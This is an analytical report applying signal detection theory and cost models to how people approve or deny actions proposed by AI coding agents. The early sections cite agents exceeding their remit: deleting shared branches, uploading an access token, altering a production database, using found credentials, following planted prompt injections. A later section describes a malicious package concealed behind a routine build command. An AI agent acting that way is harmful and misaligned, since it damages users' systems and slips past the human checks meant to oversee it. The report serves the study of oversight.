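# Human approval of mostly harmless AI agent actions: signal detection, base rates and missed harms

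## Approval prompts as a detection task

AI agents are programs, built on large language models, that carry out tasks on a computer by running commands, editing files, browsing the web and sending messages. Many of them stop before certain actions and show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse the action. People allow nearly all of them. For Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93% in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put it at 97% in August. Most of those actions are presumably harmless, so the prompt's safety value depends on whether the person notices the few that are not.

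An approver is in much the same position as a factory inspector looking for a faulty part or a radiologist looking for a tumour. Psychologists analyse such work with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide, on imperfect evidence, whether something is present. Unlike a plain count of errors, the theory separates how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily that person reports that something is there.

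### What the user sees, and why products ask

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to clean up old branches. A branch is a separate line of work in git, the program most developers use to keep the history of their code. Developers hold branches on their own machines, and a shared server holds the team's. The agent might put up either of these commands for approval:

```
git branch -d old-login
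git push origin --delete old-login
```

The `git branch -d` command deletes the programmer's own copy of the branch, and by default git refuses to do this if the branch has unmerged work. The `git push` command in this example deletes the branch from the shared server, where a colleague may still depend on it. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a real case in which an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction. It also includes cases of an agent uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and another attempting to alter a production database.

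Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. It may work towards the right goal but go further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it found. It may mistake a shared resource for a test copy. It may follow instructions that someone planted in a file or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the underlying model may pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tests each model for this, and said in March 2026 that it did not see it in practice. A person who checks each action before it runs can in principle stop all four kinds of dangerous action.

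Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found approval at run time in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined. They add that a single job in Claude Code, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can trigger dozens of prompts. How many prompts a person sees now depends a good deal on the product and its settings. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prompts appear when an action would go beyond the sandbox, which limits where the agent may write and whether it may reach the network. According to OpenAI, the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session, which prevents later prompts of that type. Since August 2026, Anthropic has started new Claude Code sessions on several plans in a mode where software judges most actions in the user's place.

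### Four outcomes

In this report, a request counts as harmful if a fully informed user would deny it because of the damage it would do, and harmless otherwise. The reviewer can approve or deny either kind, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Reviewer denies ("I see harm") | Reviewer approves ("I see no harm") |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless request | False alarm | Correct rejection |

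A user who denies an action at an approval prompt is reporting a signal, in this case a harmful action. In a laboratory task "yes" usually means "I saw the target", but at an approval prompt it means the user saw no harm. Approving a harmless action is therefore what signal detection theory calls a correct rejection.

The word "conservative" is also ambiguous. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) use it for someone who needs a lot of evidence before reporting a signal. At an approval prompt, that person approves freely. Anthropic uses the word in the opposite sense when it calls its automated reviewer "deliberately conservative", meaning that the software treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Here, "conservative" always describes a reviewer who approves more.

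Two rates fully describe a reviewer's record. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests the reviewer denies, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless requests the reviewer denies.

### The equal-variance model

Each request gives the reviewer some impression of danger, which we can represent as a single number called the evidence. An unfamiliar server address raises it, and a command that the reviewer has run a hundred times keeps it low. Harmless requests vary, and a few look alarming. We assume that their evidence values follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the values for harmful requests follow a second bell curve with the same width but a higher mean.

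Sensitivity, or d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones. As d′ grows, the curves overlap less. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/sigdet*, a help page for researchers, mentions values of up to 2 as typical.

The reviewer then sets a cut-off and denies every request whose evidence lies above it. H is the share of the harmful curve above the cut-off, and F is the share of the harmless curve above it. Raising the cut-off reduces both hits and false alarms, and lowering it increases both. The reviewer can get more hits and fewer false alarms only if the curves overlap less.

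Nobody can observe the evidence or the cut-off directly, but H and F are countable, and they are enough to work out where everything lies. Write z(q) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share q of the area below it, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The cut-off then lies −z(F) above the mean of the harmless curve and −z(H) above the mean of the harmful one. Subtracting the second distance from the first leaves the gap between the means:

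d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two means, where the curves cross:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approval, and a negative c means that they lean towards denial. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science prints the formula without the minus sign, which reverses these meanings.

A second way to express the cut-off is the likelihood-ratio threshold, β. It is the height of the harmful curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the harmless curve there, and with two normal curves of equal width it works out as

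β = exp(d′ × c)

A β of 5 means that the reviewer denies a request only when their impression of it is at least five times as probable under a harmful request as under a harmless one. This ratio doesn't account for how common harmful requests are. Stanislaw and Todorov note that c, unlike β, does not change when only sensitivity changes, so it is the better measure of a reviewer's leaning toward approving or denying. β is more convenient for finding the best threshold.

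For a reviewer who denies 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, z(0.80) = 0.842 and z(0.05) = −1.645. This gives d′ = 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49, c = −½(0.842 − 1.645) = 0.40, and a β of about 2.7. The reviewer is capable, with a mild lean towards approval. The worked example in Stanislaw and Todorov has a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.50, for a β of 0.37. At an approval prompt, that observer would deny 93% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones.

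### Two reviewers with the same miss rate

Suppose Mara and Tom each miss half of the harmful requests they review. Mara also denies 30% of the harmless ones, and Tom denies 1%.

| | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 1.15 |
| Tom | 50% | 1% | 2.33 | 1.16 | 15 |

Mara can hardly tell harmful requests from harmless ones. She denies similar proportions of both, as might happen if she read shell commands poorly. Tom can tell them apart well enough, but he approves half of the harmful requests because he denies a request only when the evidence is at least fifteen times more likely to come from a harmful request than from a harmless one.

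A stricter cut-off would help Tom but do little for Mara. If Tom moved his to the midpoint between the curves, he would catch 88% of harmful requests and deny 12% of harmless ones. With the same move, Mara would catch only 60% and deny 40%. To catch 88% by moving her cut-off alone, she would have to deny 74% of harmless requests. She needs clearer prompts or more knowledge, because telling her to be stricter would mostly produce more denials.

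A miss rate alone therefore does not show why the misses occurred. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this criticism of research on long monitoring tasks in *Beyond detection rate*. In those tasks, detections can fall because sensitivity drops or because the criterion becomes more conservative. They add that when false alarms are close to zero from the start, the two causes cannot be told apart, because the false-alarm rate has no room to fall.

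The false-alarm rate for agent approvals is low. If almost all requests are harmless, it is roughly the share of requests that users deny, which Anthropic's figures put at 3% to 7%. If a user approves everything unread, the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) are both 0, and d′ is undefined because z(0) is infinite. Researchers can correct for this, for example by replacing a count of zero with 0.5, but the corrected value still can't distinguish a person who saw the harm and let it through from one who never looked. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers planted one dangerous command in each session, but the company published only the testers' hit rate and not their false-alarm rate, so d′ can't be calculated from it.

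### A stream of 200 requests a day

Suppose a developer receives 200 approval prompts per working day and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, so the base rate, p, is 0.001. Over a five-day week, the developer receives 1,000 requests, of which one is harmful on average. By chance, about 37% of such weeks contain no harmful requests, and about 26% contain two or more.

In this job, Mara would refuse about 60 harmless requests a day, and Tom would refuse two. Each would approve one harmful request every two weeks on average, so an employer who looked only at the damage would rate them equally. A colleague who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's performance when harmful requests are rare.

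These numbers are illustrative. Two hundred a day fits Anthropic's remark that prompts ask developers for "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions daily. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, since no published base rate of harmful requests is known. Several figures in circulation resemble one:

- Users of Claude Code deny 3% of permission prompts. That measures what users do, and people also deny requests that are merely unhelpful.
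- An automated reviewer at OpenAI approved 99.1% of the Codex actions that needed permission to leave the sandbox, in a sample of the company's own traffic from March 2026. Counting actions that stayed inside, the share was 99.93%. The remainder is what the software refused, rightly or wrongly, and OpenAI says that its internal traffic contains too few of the dangerous cases.
- Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of manually approved sessions, but it drew those sessions from ones that its safety systems had already flagged.

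A true rate ten times higher or lower than 1 in 1,000 would be compatible with all of this.

### How oversight researchers came to the model

The people who first applied signal detection to the supervision of AI mostly started from law rather than coding agents. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but leaves open what would make that oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that developers often build AI systems to outperform human experts, and those same experts then have to catch the systems' mistakes.

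Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and propose signal detection theory as the framework for studying it. They distinguish a person's sensitivity to errors from response bias, the tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one. The theory is straightforward to apply to plain inaccuracies but harder to apply to unfair outputs, because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments that used signal detection theory to study how the design of information affects people who check what an AI system has extracted.

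Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, included the idea in a general framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. In their account, an overseer gathers cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. For that to succeed, the relevant cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer also needs, among other things, the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and the organisation has to be able to bear the cost.

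For approval prompts, missing or unnoticed cues mainly limit d′, while the perceived downside of stopping the work mainly shifts c. Authority and skill matter less than in most of the settings these researchers have in mind, because the approver can always deny the request. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. None of those involves a stream of short permission requests, so whether the model applies to coding agents depends on how well its assumptions hold there.

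### Where the fit is loose

The signal detection model divides requests into harmful and harmless, but damage comes in degrees. Anthropic had a language model grade flagged sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. To apply signal detection, someone has to choose a cutoff on such a scale, and every number depends on that choice. A cutoff of 3 makes harm more common than a cutoff of 7 does. It probably also lowers d′, since mildly damaging commands look more like ordinary work. The miss rate then counts a miss just above the cutoff the same as the loss of the source code.

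The assumption that the two curves are equally wide is also doubtful. Most programmers will recognise a command that wipes a disk, but a leak inside a familiar script can look like an ordinary test run, so harmful requests may well vary more than harmless ones in how dangerous they look. If the curve for harmful requests is wider, the d′ calculated from one pair of rates will change with the reviewer's willingness to deny, even if the overlap between the curves stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal-width assumption particularly suspect and point out that it cannot be tested with yes/no answers. Testing it requires graded ratings, such as a score from 1 to 6 for how dangerous each request looks, which an approve button does not collect. The d′ values for Mara and Tom are therefore a rough guide to which of them is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

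Reviewers also disagree about what is harmful. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. The game was not a controlled study, and about a third of the commands were threats, far more than in real work. Some of the disagreement was error, as when 45% of players blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which in the game only deleted old build files. But players also split almost evenly on `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints a file of personal shell settings, with 46% approving. Developers who keep passwords in that file have good reason to refuse the command, which is otherwise harmless.

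Defining harm by what a fully informed user would deny deals with this in principle, because the same command can then be harmful for one developer and harmless for another. In practice, it makes labelling hard for anyone who does not know the user's set-up. For example, Wang and colleagues note that nobody can judge a request to delete all temporary files in a project without knowing how the project uses them. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had a similar problem with its automated reviewer. When the reviewer allowed a case on six runs and blocked it on four, the usual cause was an underspecified policy or prompt. Some apparent low sensitivity may therefore reflect an unsettled standard for what counts as harmful.

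The most serious difficulty is that the deciding evidence is often not on the screen. Using `git push` to send code to a server is routine if the destination is the team's private store and a leak if it is public, but the command may look the same in both cases. The most-missed threat in the scalex.dev game was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever command the project's settings file lists under the name "analyze". The game showed the suspicious contents in a log above the prompt, but in real work a developer might have to open the file to find them, and possibly other files that the script calls. An agent may also have changed those files earlier, in steps that needed no approval or looked innocent one at a time. The signal detection model does not capture this because it treats every request as a separate trial.

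Sensitivity depends on both the reviewer and the prompt. Even an expert who reads only `npm run analyze` has a d′ close to 0 for that request, because the command doesn't show what the script does. But the reviewer may already know some of what the prompt leaves out. For example, only the programmer who typed "clean up old branches" knows whether they meant to include branches on the shared server.

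## What rare harm does to the best possible reviewer

For a reviewer with a given sensitivity, the best cut-off between approving and denying requests is the one that minimizes expected losses. When harmful requests are rare, that cut-off can favour approval so strongly that even an ideal reviewer, who always uses it, misses many of them. Most of the requests the ideal reviewer denies can also be harmless.

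### The threshold that minimises expected loss

Let K be the loss from denying a harmless request, when the agent stops or tries another route and the developer has to sort out the interruption. Let L be the loss from approving a harmful request, such as the hours a colleague spends rebuilding a deleted branch. Both are measured relative to the correct decision, which is to approve a harmless request and deny a harmful one. Neither includes the effort of reading the request, which the reviewer spends whatever the decision.

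Suppose the reviewer has looked at a request and thinks it is harmful with probability q. Approving it has an expected loss of qL, and denying it (1 − q)K, so denying is better when the odds of harm, q/(1 − q), are greater than K/L. If a harmful approval is 100 times as bad as a needless denial, the reviewer should deny any request with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful.

That probability depends on the base rate as well as on how the request looks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says that the odds of harm after seeing the request are the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The reviewer should therefore deny when the likelihood ratio is above

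β* = [(1 − p)/p] × (K/L)

*Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1973) derives the same rule for laboratory detection tasks in which all four outcomes have a payoff.

To turn β* into a cut-off, take the two bell curves from the equal-variance model, with means of 0 and d′. The likelihood ratio at evidence x is exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to β* and solving for x gives the best cut-off:

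x* = ln β*/d′ + d′/2

The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the curves, and ln β*/d′ is the ideal value of the criterion, c. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the effects of rarity and stakes on the cut-off add together, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* points out for base rates and payoffs in general. At a d′ of 2, making harm ten times rarer moves the best cut-off about 1.15 standard deviations towards approval, and making harm ten times as serious moves it back by the same amount.

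### Worked cases at a d′ of 2

The table applies the formula to a reviewer with a d′ of 2, which is at the upper end of what one statistics guide calls typical.

| Base rate, p | L/K | β* | Cut-off, x* | Hits | False alarms | Denials that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 99 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 67% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 999 | 4.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 63% |
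| 0.001 | 100 | 10 | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 0.5% |

When half of the requests are harmful and approving a harmful request is as bad as denying a harmless one, the ideal reviewer catches 84% of the harmful ones. If only 1 in 100 is harmful, the same reviewer, with the same ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, should catch about 10%. Catching more would mean denying so many harmless requests that the total loss would rise.

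Treating both errors as equally bad is unrealistic for agent approvals, since a deleted database is much worse than a needless interruption. If 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, and approving a harmful request is 100 times as bad as denying a harmless one, the ideal reviewer catches 44% of harmful requests and denies 1.6% of harmless ones. For the developer with 1,000 prompts a week, that means about 16 needless denials a week and slightly less than one harmful request stopped every two weeks.

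Tom, who missed half of the harmful requests and denied 1% of the harmless ones, might therefore be doing his job as well as possible. His β of 15 is the best threshold at this base rate if a harmful approval is about 67 times as bad as a needless denial. Mara has the same miss rate, but her β of 1.15 would be best only if a harmful approval were about 870 times as bad.

A high miss rate therefore does not by itself show whether a reviewer was inattentive or behaving rationally. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know how hard the requests were to judge. With the same base rate and an L/K of 100, the ideal reviewer catches only 4% of harmful requests at a d′ of 1, but 77% at a d′ of 3 and 92% at a d′ of 4. The harmful requests this reviewer misses are the ones that look ordinary. Someone who approves a command that plainly wipes a disk has probably not read it or not understood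 it, and the rarity of such commands does little to excuse the mistake.

The share of harmful requests that the best possible reviewer catches also depends on whose losses count. The developer bears the loss from a needless denial immediately, while the damage from a harmful approval may fall on a colleague or a customer. Suppose the loss from a harmful approval is 10 times the loss from a needless denial for the developer, and 1,000 times for the whole company. At a d′ of 2 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a developer who minimises only personal losses catches 10% of harmful requests, while one who minimises the company's losses catches 84%.

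### Why most denials stop nothing harmful

The positive predictive value is the share of denials that concern harmful requests. Out of all requests, a share pH are harmful and denied, and a share (1 − p)F are harmless and denied, so

positive predictive value = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

People often guess this number badly because they overlook p. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the mistake with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick.

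Axelsson wrote mainly about software that watches a computer network for break-ins, and calculated how many of its alarms would be genuine. The calculation assumes a small site with a few dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. It also assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

| Intrusions detected | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are genuine |
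|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | about 2% |

Detecting almost a third fewer intrusions barely changes how much an operator can trust an alarm, but a hundredfold rise in the false-alarm rate makes the alarms nearly worthless, even if the software never misses an intrusion. Axelsson concludes that how well such a system suppresses false alarms, rather than how well it recognises intrusions, limits its usefulness.

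The reason is easier to see from the odds that a denial is right, which are [p/(1 − p)] × (H/F). A hit rate of 44% can at most slightly more than double, but a false-alarm rate can fall by a factor of a thousand. For the ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 and an L/K of 100, 2.7% of denials are right. Catching every harmful request with the same number of false alarms would raise that to 6%, while keeping the hit rate at 44% and cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 22%. To catch 80% of harmful requests and be right in half of all denials, a reviewer would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, which requires a d′ of 4.

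How much a low positive predictive value matters depends on what happens after an alarm. At Axelsson's site, a single security officer with other duties has to investigate each one. A hundred false alarms a day might be few enough to check, but Axelsson expected that the officer would soon learn to ignore them all. Axelsson based this on research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, knowing of no such experiments in computer security. According to the abstract of *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless.

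A needless denial at an approval prompt usually does less damage, because the agent can explain its request or try something else. If a needless denial does only a hundredth of the damage of a harmful approval, then 36 needless denials for each harmful request stopped is a reasonable trade. Under the best policy, only a small share of denials would stop a harmful request, so a small share is not a sign that the reviewer has become too nervous.

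Axelsson's argument applies more directly to the prompts themselves, because a prompt is also an alarm, which a person is meant to answer by checking for danger. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, only 0.1% of prompts are genuine warnings. That is a twentieth of the 2% at which Axelsson thought nobody would care about an alarm any more.

The same arithmetic makes approvals look reliable. When the ideal reviewer with a 44% hit rate approves an action, it is harmless 99.94% of the time, barely more than the 99.9% for someone who approves everything unread. Axelsson likewise found that the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detection rate. Users are therefore unlikely to learn from experience whether their checking does any good.

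### What an approval rate can reveal

Companies that make agents can easily count how often users approve. The denial rate is the sum of the two kinds of denial:

denial rate = pH + (1 − p)F

A perfect detector has an H of 1 and an F of 0, so its denial rate equals the base rate. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, it approves 99.9% of requests. Perfect reviewing and no reviewing would therefore both produce an approval rate close to 100%.

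Anthropic gives a denial rate of 3% for Claude Code. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, as assumed above, at most 1 denial in 30 stops a harm, even if users deny every harmful request. The other denials block harmless requests. This maximum is the base rate divided by the denial rate, so it would rise to 1 in 3 if 1 request in 100 were harmful.

We can infer almost nothing from the 3% denial rate about how often users catch harmful requests. The false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless requests they deny, is 2.9% if they catch every harmful request and 3.0% if they catch none. A person who denies 3% of requests at random catches 3% of the harmful ones, while an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 and the same denial rate catches 54%. A company that looked only at approval rates could not tell the two apart.

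The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users is, on its own, weak evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that many of them click through reflexively, though they may well do so. The ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2 and an L/K of 100 approves slightly more requests, 98.4%. Anthropic also planted known dangerous commands and counted the denials, which is a better test because it measures the hit rate directly.

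Many denials have nothing to do with danger. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Most of these users probably wanted a different approach, rather than to prevent damage. Some denials at permission prompts, where the denial rate is 3%, probably have the same cause. A developer might deny a test run because it is slow, or an edit because it touches the wrong file. Anthropic takes the gap between the two rates as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also gives the user much more to disagree with than a single command does.

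In the signal detection model, denying a harmless request out of preference counts as a false alarm, even though the user has made no mistake and the denial does no harm or even helps. A false-alarm rate taken from usage data therefore overstates how often users mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones, and a d′ calculated from it is too low. Correcting for this would require asking users why they denied a request.

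### People adjust their cut-off too little

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer moves the cut-off all the way to β*. In experiments, people usually move it in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call sluggish beta. Many papers call it conservatism, which here means that the cut-off stays too close to neutral, whichever side the optimum is on.

Healy and Kubovy (1977) tested this in *A comparison of recognition memory to numerical decision*, using a task that did not depend on keen eyesight or memory. Twelve Yale students saw people's heights as five-digit numbers, in tenths of a millimetre, and had to decide whether each person was a man or a woman. The two sets of heights overlapped, as in the equal-variance model. Before each block of 40 trials, the computer showed the students whether 20 or only 10 of the heights would be men's and made them confirm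 the numbers. After each answer, they learned whether it was correct.

When the share of men fell from a half to a quarter, the students should have raised β from 1 to 3, but on average they raised it only from 1.26 to 1.65. Another twelve students, who had to say whether they had seen a number before, did not adjust. Their β was 1.36 when half of the numbers were old and 1.35 when a quarter were. In a second experiment with 36 people, the shifts were again much smaller than ideal, though they grew with practice. In the easier of two height tasks, β reached 1.88 by the last block in which a quarter of the heights were men's.

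Later studies found similar results. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* (2017), the ideal β was again 3, but the average was 1.34 for people who learned by responding and 1.15 for people who learned by observing. Both averages rose towards the optimum over the session. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) reports five conditions with about 200 people each. Some conditions changed people's expectations and others changed the rewards. In every condition, people shifted their criteria to less extreme values than those that would have earned the most.

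This is consistent with the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets as targets become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to a shift in the criterion. The criterion can shift far enough to cause many misses and still fall short of β*.

Researchers disagree about why people adjust too little. People may misjudge how often events occur or how far the two kinds of evidence overlap. They may also follow a poor rule, such as giving each answer about as often as it is correct instead of always choosing the one more likely to be correct. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* (2019) gives evidence that a poor rule is part of the explanation, because people were more sluggish when they chose between two answers than when they set the cut-off themselves. Misjudged frequencies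 should have affected both tasks equally.

Winterfeldt and Edwards offer a simpler reason why people miss the best cut-off, since a wrong one often reduces the expected payoff very little. They calculate that in a symmetrical detection task, a cut-off one standard deviation from the best position loses about 10% of the expected winnings or less, so people have little reason to search for the exact optimum. The loss grows when base rates are extreme or the stakes are high, and for approval prompts it also depends on the direction of the error. With a d′ of 2, a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and an L/K of 100, a cut-off one standard deviation too permissive raises the expected loss by 23%, while one that is one standard deviation too strict doubles it.

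### Whether sluggishness helps when the harm is large

The best threshold for denying an action is higher when harm is rarer and lower when harm is more serious, so the effect of sluggishness depends on which influence is stronger. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the two cancel out when the loss from a harmful approval is 999 times the loss from a needless denial. If the ratio is smaller, a sluggish reviewer denies more actions than the ideal reviewer would, and if it is larger, the sluggish reviewer approves more.

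Healy and Kubovy's students made about a quarter of the ideal adjustment in the first height task, measured on the logarithmic scale that determines the cut-off. Suppose an approver with a d′ of 2 also moves only a quarter of the way from a neutral β of 1 to β* on the same scale.

| L/K | Ideal hits | Ideal false alarms | Sluggish hits | Sluggish false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 1.6% | 76% | 9.9% |
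| 1,000 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 56% | 90% | 24% |

With an L/K of 100, the sluggish reviewer stops more harm than the ideal reviewer, but the extra needless denials outweigh the benefit. Per 1,000 requests, the sluggish reviewer's misses and needless denials together cause a loss equal to 123 needless denials, against 72 for the ideal reviewer. Approving everything would cause a loss equal to 100, so the sluggish reviewer would do better not to review at all. With an L/K of 10,000, the sluggish reviewer lets through about six times as many harmful requests as the ideal reviewer, and the expected loss is about 70% higher. At this ratio, the ideal reviewer would deny more than half of all harmless requests, which few developers would put up with.

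These figures are a long extrapolation. The students faced a change in base rate from 1 in 2 to 1 in 4, which requires a threefold increase in β. Going from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,000 requires a 999-fold increase, before accounting for the stakes, and nobody knows whether people would still make a quarter of the required adjustment.

People also may not respond equally to rarity and to stakes. Winterfeldt and Edwards cite a 1966 experiment by Ulehla and Schmaltz in which changes in base rates moved people's criteria more than changes in payoffs did. An approver sees harmless actions hundreds of times a week but may never have seen a serious loss. An approver who made half the ideal adjustment for rarity and none for the stakes would still approve too many actions. With a d′ of 2 and an L/K of 100, their hit rate would be 23% instead of the ideal 44%.

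## When approving without reading is rational

The ideal reviewer in the calculations so far reads every request and loses nothing by doing so. A real developer gives up working time to read each one. If that time is worth more than the harm that reading is likely to prevent, the developer does better to approve the request unread.

### The value of reading one request

Suppose approval is the default, so that a user who doesn't read a request approves it. The expected loss from unread approval is then pL, the base rate times the loss from approving a harmful request. A user who reads catches a share H of the harmful requests, which saves pHL on average. The same user also denies a share F of the harmless requests, which costs (1 − p)FK. The time and attention spent on one request have a cost of their own, r. Reading pays only if

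pHL − (1 − p)FK > r

The left-hand side is the value of reading. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000, d′ is 2 and each needless denial costs $2. Reading takes 15 seconds and the developer's time is worth $100 an hour, so r is about $0.42. The reviewer uses the best cut-off, β*, for each level of harm.

| Loss from a harmful approval, L | Hits | False alarms | Value of reading | Value minus reading cost |
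|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 44% | 1.6% | $0.06 | −$0.36 |
| $800 | 71% | 7.2% | $0.42 | about 0 |
| $2,000 | 84% | 16% | $1.37 | $0.95 |
| $10,000 | 96% | 42% | $8.80 | $8.38 |

If a harmful approval costs $200, reading is worth about 6 cents, or two seconds of the developer's time, so approving without reading is clearly better. Reading breaks even when a harmful approval costs about $800, and at $10,000 it is worth nearly $9.

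Greater skill lowers the break-even point, which is about $1,450 for a reviewer with a d′ of 1 and about $550 for one with a d′ of 3. A perfect reviewer, who catches every harmful request and never denies a harmless one, saves pL per request. At this base rate and reading cost, even that reviewer should read only if a harmful approval costs more than $417.

At very high stakes, denying every request unread loses less than approving every request unread. With an L of $10,000, unread approval loses an average of $10 per request, while unread denial loses only $2. Reading each request would reduce the loss by only another $0.80, which is still more than reading costs. In practice, a user who denied everything would get no work out of the agent, so each denial would cost far more than $2.

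Reading only the prompt doesn't help the user judge a command such as `npm run analyze`, because the command doesn't show what its script will do. The user could open the script, but if that takes five minutes, r rises to $8.33. At a d′ of 2, checking would then be worthwhile only if the harm would cost at least about $9,500.

### A glance at the command's name

Users can recognise a command's name in a fraction of a second and use it to decide whether to read the full request. A request to delete files is more likely to be harmful than a request to list them, so users can apply the base rate for that kind of command instead of the overall base rate. If L is $200 and the other figures are unchanged, reading is worthwhile when at least about 1 request in 250 is harmful.

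Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests have names that suggest risk, such as `rm` (which deletes files) or `git push`, and that these 50 account for 80% of the harm.

| Command name | Requests | Harmful, on average | Base rate | Value of reading one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests risk | 50 | 0.8 | 1.6% | $2.42 |
| Looks routine | 950 | 0.2 | 0.02% | $0.004 |

Reading the 50 risky-looking requests costs about $21 and saves about $121. Reading the other 950 would cost nearly $400 and save less than $4. Reading the 50 is also better than denying them all unread. It leaves a total loss of about $60 from misses, needless denials and reading time, while denying them all would lose $98.

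The example slightly overstates the benefit of selective reading. The reviewer's d′ of 2 already includes evidence from the command's name, so the rest of the evidence probably separates harmful from harmless requests less well than a d′ of 2 implies. A user who reads selectively also approves every harmful request with a harmless-looking name. For the developer with 1,000 prompts a week, that is one harmful request every five weeks on average.

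Attackers have reason to use such names. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program. The project depends on a malicious package, whose build script copies the user's login key for other machines and changes the user's command-line settings. The approval prompt shows only the build command. A user who relies on names would rationally approve it without reading further, and most users who read the whole prompt would approve it too.

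### Rational inattention

The calculations above assume that people either read an action fully or not at all, but people can also skim. Economists study this choice using a framework called rational inattention, which Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, credit to the economist Christopher Sims. In it, people decide how much to learn and what to learn about before they act, and getting more information takes more effort.

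The framework measures information as a reduction in entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. For a request with a probability p of being harmful, the entropy in nats is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm has 0.0079. The framework subtracts λ from the user's expected utility for each nat by which attention is expected to reduce the uncertainty. Matějka and McKay justify this measure by imagining someone who pays for each yes-or-no question, so that the cost is proportional to the expected number of questions.

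Let D be the share of all requests that the user denies. Matějka and McKay show that the best strategy has a specific form. For a harmful request, the chance of denial is

D / [D + (1 − D)e^(−L/λ)]

When information takes little effort to get or the harm is large, e^(−L/λ) is close to 0 and the user denies nearly every harmful request. But the formula also holds if D is 0 and the user never denies anything, so we can't use it to determine when ignoring every prompt is optimal.

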